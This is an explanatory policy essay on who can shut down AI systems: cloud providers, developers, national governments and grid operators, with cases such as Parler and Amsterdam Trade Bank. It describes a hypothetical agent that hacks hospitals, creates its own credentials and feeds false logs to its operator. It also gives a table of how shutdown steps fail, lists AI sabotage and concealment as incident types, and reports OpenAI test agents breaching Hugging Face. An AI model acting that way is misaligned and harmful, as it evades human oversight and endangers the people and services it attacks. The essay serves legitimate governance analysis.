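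This is good advice for the insurer, whose customers should not go unpaid because of a dispute between a developer and a government. But the same automatic fallback also defeats a stop ordered by an authority. If the authority finds that the agent is wrongly rejecting claims and has the first developer cut the insurer off, the rejections may continue on the second model, even though nobody at the insurer has decided to defy the authority or perhaps even knows about the order.

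The insurer could set its software to pass claims to staff whenever a supplier deliberately cuts off access, and to use the second model only for ordinary faults. The software would have to tell the two apart, but a failed request may look the same in both cases. IANS recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose suspensions and access restrictions. Such a notice would help if it arrived with the first failed request in a form the software could read, but an e-mail to the legal department would come too late.

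## The case for the cloud provider, and the removal of Parler

If a developer cuts off the hypothetical insurer, the claims software keeps running on its second model. The cloud provider can stop the software itself, whichever model it is using, without the insurer's agreement.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for using this power. It proposes that governments treat large suppliers of computing much as they treat banks. A bank checks who its customers are, keeps records, looks into suspicious payments and can refuse to handle them. A cloud provider would protect the models on its machines from theft, record who uses how much computing, check that customers are doing what they claim, and cut off those who break the rules.

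The comparison depends on how concentrated the industry is. Training and running the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and far fewer companies can supply that many than can offer bank accounts. A regulator would deal with only a few firms, each of which typically serves several AI companies. The provider also knows who is paying, what hardware they requested and how long they used it, because it needs this information for billing. A customer may give a false name, but Heim and colleagues think it would be very hard or impossible to disguise the hardware used and the length of use.

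Providers can also enforce a decision against a customer who refuses to stop. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible", because providers control both the hardware and the software that manages it, and already close accounts for their own reasons. They also suggest milder steps, such as turning off one workload or reducing a customer's share of computing during an investigation.

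Their proposal covers only the most advanced AI, where a single customer's computing may cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models. The insurer's claims agent would also be far too small to qualify. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the argument to models in everyday use. The companies that rent out machines for training also handle requests to finished models, so the same identity checks and records could in principle apply to that use too.

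### How AWS closes an account

The AWS Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of the listed grounds applies. These include a security risk, possible harm to AWS or its other customers, possible fraud, anything that could expose someone to legal liability, a serious breach of the agreement, and an unpaid bill. The conduct of the customer's own users also counts. AWS may suspend all of the services or only some, so the contract would allow it to turn off one part of the insurer's system and leave the rest running.

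Ending the contract usually takes longer. AWS can end it without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. It can end it immediately if the problem that led to a suspension can't be fixed, or if the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. It can also end it immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". The wording about requests appears to let AWS close an account at a government's request even when no law requires it to. By comparison, AWS normally promises 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important feature from customers generally.

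The clauses on suspension and termination take away the customer's right to use the services, but they don't mention running machines or digital keys. A careful customer would assume that a job may stop at any point. Keys to AWS's own services are of little use once AWS blocks the account, but the agent's keys to the payments company stay valid.

After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's data in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it, provided the customer has paid its bills. AWS does not promise this when it terminates for misconduct or to satisfy a government. It makes customers responsible for their own backups.

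Losing access to the closed account could be worse for the insurer than losing the agent, because its staff need the claims records stored there to work out who has already received money. A copy of the data with another company would solve this problem. A full standby copy of the software would too, but it would also let the agent start up again elsewhere.

A suspended customer can return as soon as AWS lifts the suspension, but the suspension clause sets no deadline for that decision and provides no appeal. AWS can choose whether to charge for the time the customer was locked out.

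### Parler loses its host

Parler was a social network, not an AI service, but its removal is a useful example of account termination because court records document the contract and the timing. The company, founded in 2018, presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed as few posts as it could. It had run on AWS since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021.

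The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) describes the dispute between AWS and Parler. AWS said it had spent weeks raising posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had not dealt with them quickly or well enough. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, recalled that AWS had seemed in these exchanges to want more of Parler's business.

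On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Two days later Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and people speculated that he would move to Parler. Parler reported that installations of its app rose 355 per cent. It acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence", which it blamed on the surge.

Google removed Parler's app from its store on 8 January, and Apple did the same on 9 January. AWS e-mailed Parler on 9 January to say that Parler clearly had no effective way to comply with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". AWS gave Parler until 11.59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 10 January. AWS suspended its services at some point that night, and Parler went offline.

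The app stores had stopped new downloads, but people who already had Parler could keep using it until AWS suspended service, which left the app with no servers to connect to. AWS chose to wait about a day after giving notice, though the contract allowed it to suspend service immediately.

The shutdown was complete on AWS's own machines, but it was imprecise. Parler had 15 million accounts and a backlog of 26,000 posts, and every account holder lost the service, including people who had never posted anything violent. Parler was responsible for removing individual posts. Once AWS had decided that Parler couldn't or wouldn't do so, the obvious remaining option was to close the whole network.

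### Ten days in court

Parler sued on the morning of 11 January. It claimed that AWS had broken the contract, conspired with Twitter against a competitor and wrongly interfered with its business, and it asked for an immediate order restoring the service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to proceed without hearing from AWS. Both sides filed their arguments by the 13th, and she held a hearing by video on the 14th and denied the order on the 21st. The decision took ten days, which is quick for a court, and Parler was without its host throughout.

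Parler's contract claim failed because of the contract's wording. Parler pointed to a clause that gave either side 30 days to fix a serious breach. But the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately upon notice whenever it had grounds to suspend Parler. Any breach was grounds for suspension, and Parler had not denied that it was in breach. AWS argued that it had only suspended Parler, but Rothstein thought the distinction made no difference at this stage because the contract permitted both.

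The conspiracy claim also failed. Parler alleged that AWS had punished it for posts of a kind that went unpunished on Twitter, but it offered no evidence that AWS and Twitter had discussed the matter. AWS also could not have cut off Twitter's feed, because it did not yet host it. The claim of wrongful interference failed for much the same reasons.

Parler also said that the shutdown threatened it with extinction. Rothstein accepted that such harm might be irreparable but made no finding that it was likely, and noted Parler's admission that money could make up for much of it. She added that making AWS restore the service before Parler had a better moderation system would bring back the violent posts, which would not be in the public interest.

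Rothstein ruled only on whether to restore the service while the case went on, and did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 and filed a new one in a Washington state court.

A customer in Parler's position today would have a slightly better contract. AWS could still suspend the customer at once, which would take its site down, but could end the agreement immediately only if the problem could not be fixed. The current agreement also excludes liability for lost profits and for the services being unavailable, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A court might refuse to order AWS to restore the service because damages would be enough, and the contract might then leave the customer with almost no damages to collect.

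On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a minimal website, running through a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021) in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. It returned as a working social network on 15 February, hosted by a small company called SkySilk, after AWS had kept it down for five weeks. That was long enough to prevent further incitement before the presidential inauguration on 20 January, if that was the aim, but it did not close Parler permanently. The app stores kept the app out for longer, with Apple readmitting it in May 2021 and Google in September 2022.

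### What a provider can see

AWS could judge Parler's posts because they were public and people reported them, but most AI workloads are private. Nobody outside an insurer, for example, can look up which claims its AI agent has rejected.

A provider can still estimate how much computing a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of use and the share of capacity in use. Power consumption and network traffic give clues about the type of work. Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on this kind of data from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy.

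Those results may not carry over to a commercial data centre, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warn that an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

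Better classifiers wouldn't help much with the claims agent. An agent that pays forged invoices uses about as much power as one that pays genuine ones. To tell the two agents apart, the provider would have to read the customer's data, which AWS promises not to do except to run the service or comply with the law. Heim and colleagues concede that providers could not stop a single model, rather than a whole account, without looking at the customer's code or data.

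Closer monitoring could intrude on customers' privacy and still miss misuse. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects tracking models in use to be more intrusive than tracking large training runs, because the provider would need to learn something about what the computing was for. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that misuse would require enough computing to stand out from a provider's normal traffic. Confidential computing might ease the privacy problem by using special hardware that lets a customer prove one fact about a workload without revealing the rest. In 2024 Heim and colleagues described its use for this purpose as still unproven in practice.

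In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft does not read its customers' content, so it reviewed its own financial records, documents and messages instead. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but it continued its cyber-security work for the country.

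Microsoft's action was much more precise than AWS's treatment of Parler, but also much slower. It came seven weeks after press reports gave Microsoft the information it had lacked. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre.

A provider that knows less than Microsoft eventually did has to shut services off less selectively. If the insurer runs everything under one account, closing that account stops the claims agent along with the website where customers report accidents and the system that answers their calls. The insurer could let the provider stop only the agent by running it under a separate account, but that is the insurer's decision, and a customer that expects the provider to intervene has no reason to make it easy.

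### Moving to another host

Parler, a large network that many companies did not want to be associated with, needed five weeks to find a new host. An insurer that kept a standby copy of its AI system with another provider could switch within minutes.

Heim and colleagues compare this kind of evasion to "structuring", where criminals break a large payment into small ones so that the bank won't report it. They argue that it would be difficult for developers of the most advanced models. Suppose the law applies to training runs above a limit set slightly higher than the biggest run so far. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to split the work among more than ten providers to stay below the limit at each one. Few providers have that much capacity, and splitting a training run among them would be slow and hard to hide.

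This answer works well for training but poorly for most AI services in use. The claims agent needs only a few rented machines, which hundreds of companies can supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several providers or countries. *Beyond Training* cites a writer named Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete because people can run them in so many places.

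The largest AI companies can also escape a cloud provider's control, because some own their data centres and others have close financial ties to a provider. Google builds data centres for its own models, Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon has backed Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Without such measures, a provider's power to switch off AI systems would work better against small customers than against the developers that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

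### A private company's decision

Rothstein pointed out that Parler was not claiming a violation of its right to free speech, because that right protects Americans against the government, not AWS. A customer that loses its host therefore has to rely mainly on the contract, which the host wrote. AWS decided that Parler had broken the rules, chose the penalty and set the deadline. The court considered only whether Parler was likely to win its claims and whether restoring the service was justified.

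This may have been the right outcome in Parler's case. But a cloud provider, like a developer, could cut off a competitor, and the largest providers all sell AI services. Parler had no evidence for its suspicion that AWS was helping a competitor, but another customer might have evidence and would still be offline while it made its case.

Heim and colleagues would not leave the decision to the provider alone. They call for formal rules on who may use large-scale computing, a clear division of authority between government and industry, and a way for customers to appeal and seek redress. The provider would then mostly carry out other people's decisions. They also want oversight of providers, perhaps through licences. The case for the provider therefore rests more on its technical power than on its judgement.

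### Know-your-customer rules

AWS asks new customers for a valid e-mail address and form of payment. A customer it has banned could try again under another name, so proposals to use cloud providers as regulators usually include "know your customer" checks like those at banks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes legally requiring providers to refuse large amounts of computing to anyone whose identity they have not verified. Under an earlier scheme by Egan and Heim, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, providers would count each customer's hours on advanced chips, without looking at the customer's data, and raise a warning as the total approached a legal limit.

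The United States has been working on such a rule since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud providers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department published a proposal covering both in January 2024. The proposal would also have let the government make providers restrict or close accounts, but only where foreign customers had a record of malicious cyber activity. It did not cover dangerous AI systems run by American companies.

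Business groups objected to the rule, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes to deter abuse, based on good security practice, would work better than identity checks. The Commerce Department stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert, another tracker, records no step after the consultation closed.

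A separate rule on chip exports came into force on 19 November 2026. According to the announcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to prevent foreign companies from getting round export restrictions by using American chips remotely. Until then they had been largely free to do so, because BIS had taken the position since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

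Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to certain foreign customers. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and data centres that share work over a network may have to combine their totals.

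The rule is mainly about licences for chips, but a data-centre operator can hardly comply without finding out who ultimately owns its large customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to review their customer checks and contracts promptly. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that fails to get one may have to shut down a customer's AI workload because of who owns the customer, even if the workload has done no harm.

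## The case for governments

A developer, a deploying firm and a cloud provider can each stop its own systems or cut off its own customers, but only a government can give orders to the whole industry. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a developer that withdraws a profitable model on its own may lose customers to a less careful rival. If the law makes every developer withdraw models with the same fault, no developer can win customers by keeping a faulty model available.

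A state can also act against a company that refuses to switch off its AI system. If the hypothetical insurer left its agent running because wrongful rejections saved it money, a regulator with suitable powers could demand the records, order the insurer to stop using the agent, and fine it until it complied.

Governments also answer to voters. AWS chose Parler's penalty and deadline by itself, whereas a minister who shuts down a service has to defend the decision in public and can lose office over it. Voters seem to care about the subject. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted development paused. Klaassen and Frazier nevertheless think current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets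 shut off and when a shutdown is justified.

The case for governments is weaker because a government rarely runs the computers an AI system uses or sees the system's traffic. It usually has to order a company to switch the system off, and it may depend on a company to learn that there is a problem.

### A developer asks for regulation

Some developers want governments to have this power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US government should regulate the most powerful models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model before release for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would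 limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

Anthropic's accompanying proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Quartz (2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses a "systemic risk".

Opponents suspect the plan's backers of self-interest. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that it keeps cheap generics off the market, and quotes the technologist Arnaud Bertrand's summary of the plan: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition." The investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) replies that many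 industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one. But the power would also apply to Anthropic, and Amodei's limits on it would protect competitors from arbitrary decisions too. Another argument for a statute is that governments may act without one. Two days after Amodei's essay, the US government used export-control law to take two Claude models offline. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that Washington had enormous power over such models and no coherent framework for using it.

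### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American attempt at such a framework is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would first make large AI companies keep a working off switch. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Each covered company would need to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down.

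The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, under a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term that echoes O'Brien and colleagues. A company might slow a model down, disable one capability, or move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

An AI system falls under the bill if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it does all of the following:

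- operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it;
- makes it available to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
- earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The bill does not specify whether its revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's qualifying models together. If it applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover a model launched this summer during the months when people know least about how it behaves, because the model earned nothing last year. If it applies to all of them together, the largest developers would always be covered. CISA could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every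 year.

### Does the bill reach cloud providers?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as a duty on developers, but the definition of a covered company does not require it to have trained the model. AWS, for example, sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock, its hosted service. If AWS earned $500 million from qualifying models in a year, it would appear to be covered alongside the developers.

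The company must be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity", and AWS could argue that this excludes Claude because Claude is Anthropic's technology. The argument looks weak, since the definition depends on who operates and sells a system, but a company facing a shutdown order would try it.

The bill would probably not cover a company that only rents out machines, because its customer makes the model available. The bill would therefore not regulate account termination. It also doesn't cover the insurer, which uses models without selling access to them. It could cover a software company that earned more than $500 million from an assistant built on someone else's model.

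### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
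- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These thresholds are uneven. An agent that pursues an unintended goal qualifies even if it harms nobody, while an AI system that causes $90 million of damage through an ordinary malfunction does not. Read literally, the unintended-goal threshold could cover many everyday failures, although any order would have to be proportionate. The insurer's wrongful rejections would almost certainly not qualify.

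All four kinds exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in August Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by AI models as a reason to pass it this year. But that breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model the company had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill might not have covered it.

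OpenAI's critics could answer that this was no longer a test once the agents reached another company's computers. The bill supports them by defining red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined. CISA could not supply a definition by rule, because its power to revise definitions does not extend to incidents. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the bill doesn't clearly cover this case.

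### Orders, appeals and fines

An order could require any action that companies must be able to perform, from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and operating records, warn operators and users where it could, and confirm that it had finished. CISA would then check by audit or inspection, which is sensible because an agent's own software often reports a stop that has not fully happened.

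The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a company that had fixed the fault would have no clear way to end the order.

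These rules favour quick action once the government knows about an incident, but companies would have up to 15 days to report one.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $178 million a day, so the larger fine would take roughly a ninth of its daily revenue. A company that badly wanted to keep a model running could afford that for a while. The stronger threat is probably that the Attorney General could ask a federal court to compel compliance.

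In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), concerns oversight of the most advanced models. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules may replace weaker state ones but opposes preventing states from setting stricter ones. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws, though Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised bill text had followed.

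### California, the European Union and China

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring an off switch for some AI models, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself, and any modified versions under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies controlled by others.

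California's SB 1047 would not have given any official a general power to order a shutdown, and the state's attorney general would have had to go to court. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* somewhat overstates the bill by treating it as the most direct attempt at a kill switch for governments. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how risky their use was, and could give the public false confidence. The state's later law, SB 53, requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but not to build an off switch.

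On paper, the EU already has broader powers under Article 79 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a national regulator finds that such a system breaks the Act, the regulator can order the responsible company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the regulator can itself restrict or ban the system. A recall can include disabling systems that customers already use.

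Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Before doing so, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A developer that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's powers cover more kinds of harm than the American bill does, but their procedures suit a defective product better than an agent that is spreading quickly.

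China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, focus on content. A company that finds its public service producing illegal material must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also restrict or cut off users who break the law. Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to fix a violation or the case is serious, and can have foreign services blocked. Illegal material includes content that the state considers a threat to its authority, so regulators can use the same powers against dangerous services and politically inconvenient ones. This risk makes it easier to understand why Amodei insists on a short list of dangers.

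### Britain debates a last resort

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running there. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

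The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life. Like Lieu's bill, the amendment would let the government act before any catastrophe, but only after such a compromise. It would also require data centres to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises.

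The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days. If officials entered a site to turn systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The American bill offers no compensation.

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Another peer, Baroness Kidron, tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and language models.

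*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A week later the Cabinet Office rejected a kill switch, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Its spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (reproduced in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than most ministers, agreed that a British switch would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

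This is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but a weaker one against having it. The minister's order would be useless against an agent running abroad. But the government could stop an agent that was attacking British hospitals from a British data centre, and doing so would help even if the same model stayed available in other countries.

In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to consider stronger protection against loss of control and better reporting of near misses, and to plan how to respond to incidents involving agents. It announced no shutdown power. Parliament can still add one to the bill, but is unlikely to do so without the government's support.

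### Cutting off the electricity

If every other measure fails, a government might try to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, list this as the last of six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deploying firm | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
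| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
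| 6 | Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Cutting electricity comes last because it is the most expensive and least precise response. A government would consider it only if the earlier steps had failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why they might: the developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so it would not simply be bad luck if they happened together.

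In the paper's example, a medium-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

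Officials would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so many more sites could host one, and those sites tend to be smaller and harder to notice. If the agent could copy itself to another site faster than officials could find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably not work.

Cutting the grid connection may not stop the machines, even at the right site, because data centres are built to survive power cuts. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators during a heatwave, so that households could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). To stop the machines, somebody would also have to disable the generators and batteries, either by getting into the building or by persuading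 the operator to do it.

A sudden disconnection can also affect people far from the data centre. ZURB's news digest *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes how a power line failed outside Washington and data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds. Lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. Disconnecting one site would disturb the grid much less than losing many at once, but officials would face a similar problem with an agent spread over several large sites.

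Legal authority is the other source of delay. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials would have to go to court if the companies did not act voluntarily. A judge can issue a temporary order in much less than the ten days Parler waited for its ruling, but officials would still need to identify the site, the operator and a legal basis for the order. They might disregard these obstacles in a civilisational emergency, but the paper is about a serious, less extreme danger, during which people still expect the government to obey the law.

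Neither of the proposed shutdown powers fits that case well. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably cover the developer, which could not stop the adapted agent. The firm could stop it, but would probably earn too little for the Act to apply. Sobel's amendment would let a minister give orders to the data centre, but it applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A firm's private hacking agent might be available to neither.

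## The case against any foreign switch

The view that no foreign company or government should be able to switch off a country's essential computing is common in Europe and India. It starts from the concern that a minister who shuts down a service answers to voters at home, while the people who lose the service may live in another country.

Europe has few suppliers to choose from. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 72 per cent of its cloud market, according to legal scholar Christakis's *When Governments Pull the Plug* (2025). EU companies' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) cites a Commission estimate that the EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT of all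 kinds.

A European insurer that falls out with one of these providers can move to another. But a second American provider is no protection against the American government, which can give both the same order. The government might not even need to give it, since a country that fears losing its hospital records may give way in a trade dispute. Benjamin Revcolevschi, who runs the French provider OVHcloud, compared the cloud to a water tap and asked what would happen if someone closed it. (His company sells the alternative.)

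Christakis stresses that cut-offs of this kind have been rare and narrow. The best-known cases mostly concern Microsoft's e-mail and office software, not AI. They still matter for AI because an AI claims agent running on a rented server depends on the same companies and is subject to the same laws.

### A solvent bank loses its e-mail

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a small Dutch lender whose main shareholder was Russia's Alfa Bank. On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States put the Dutch bank on a sanctions list. The EU had listed its ultimate Russian owners but not the bank itself, according to the insolvency scholar Wessels.

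Microsoft took the bank's IT systems offline about a week later, and staff lost their e-mail. Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw the bank's document storage. Other suppliers left too, including one that connected the bank to the euro payment system Sepa, and three large banks blocked its accounts, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. On 22 April a Dutch court declared the bank bankrupt, although it was solvent.

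Microsoft was not the only cause of the bank's failure, because a bank that can't make payments will fail even if its e-mail works. But Microsoft also withheld the records that the court-appointed trustees needed to wind up the business. The trustees had set up a foundation outside the sanctioned group. Microsoft considered this a blatant attempt to evade the sanctions and wanted the trustees to get an exemption from the American and European authorities first.

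On 3 May a court in Amsterdam gave Microsoft 48 hours to open the records or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million. The judge saw no significant sanctions risk in helping the trustees, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a note on the case by the Dutch law firm VBK. He also accused Microsoft of playing hide-and-seek over which of its companies the trustees should sue. Two days later one of the trustees expected a deal and no fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022). Amazon had co-operated quickly.

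A ruling held Microsoft to Dutch law, but it came almost three weeks after the cut-off, when the bank had already stopped operating.

### A prosecutor's account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which was investigating Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

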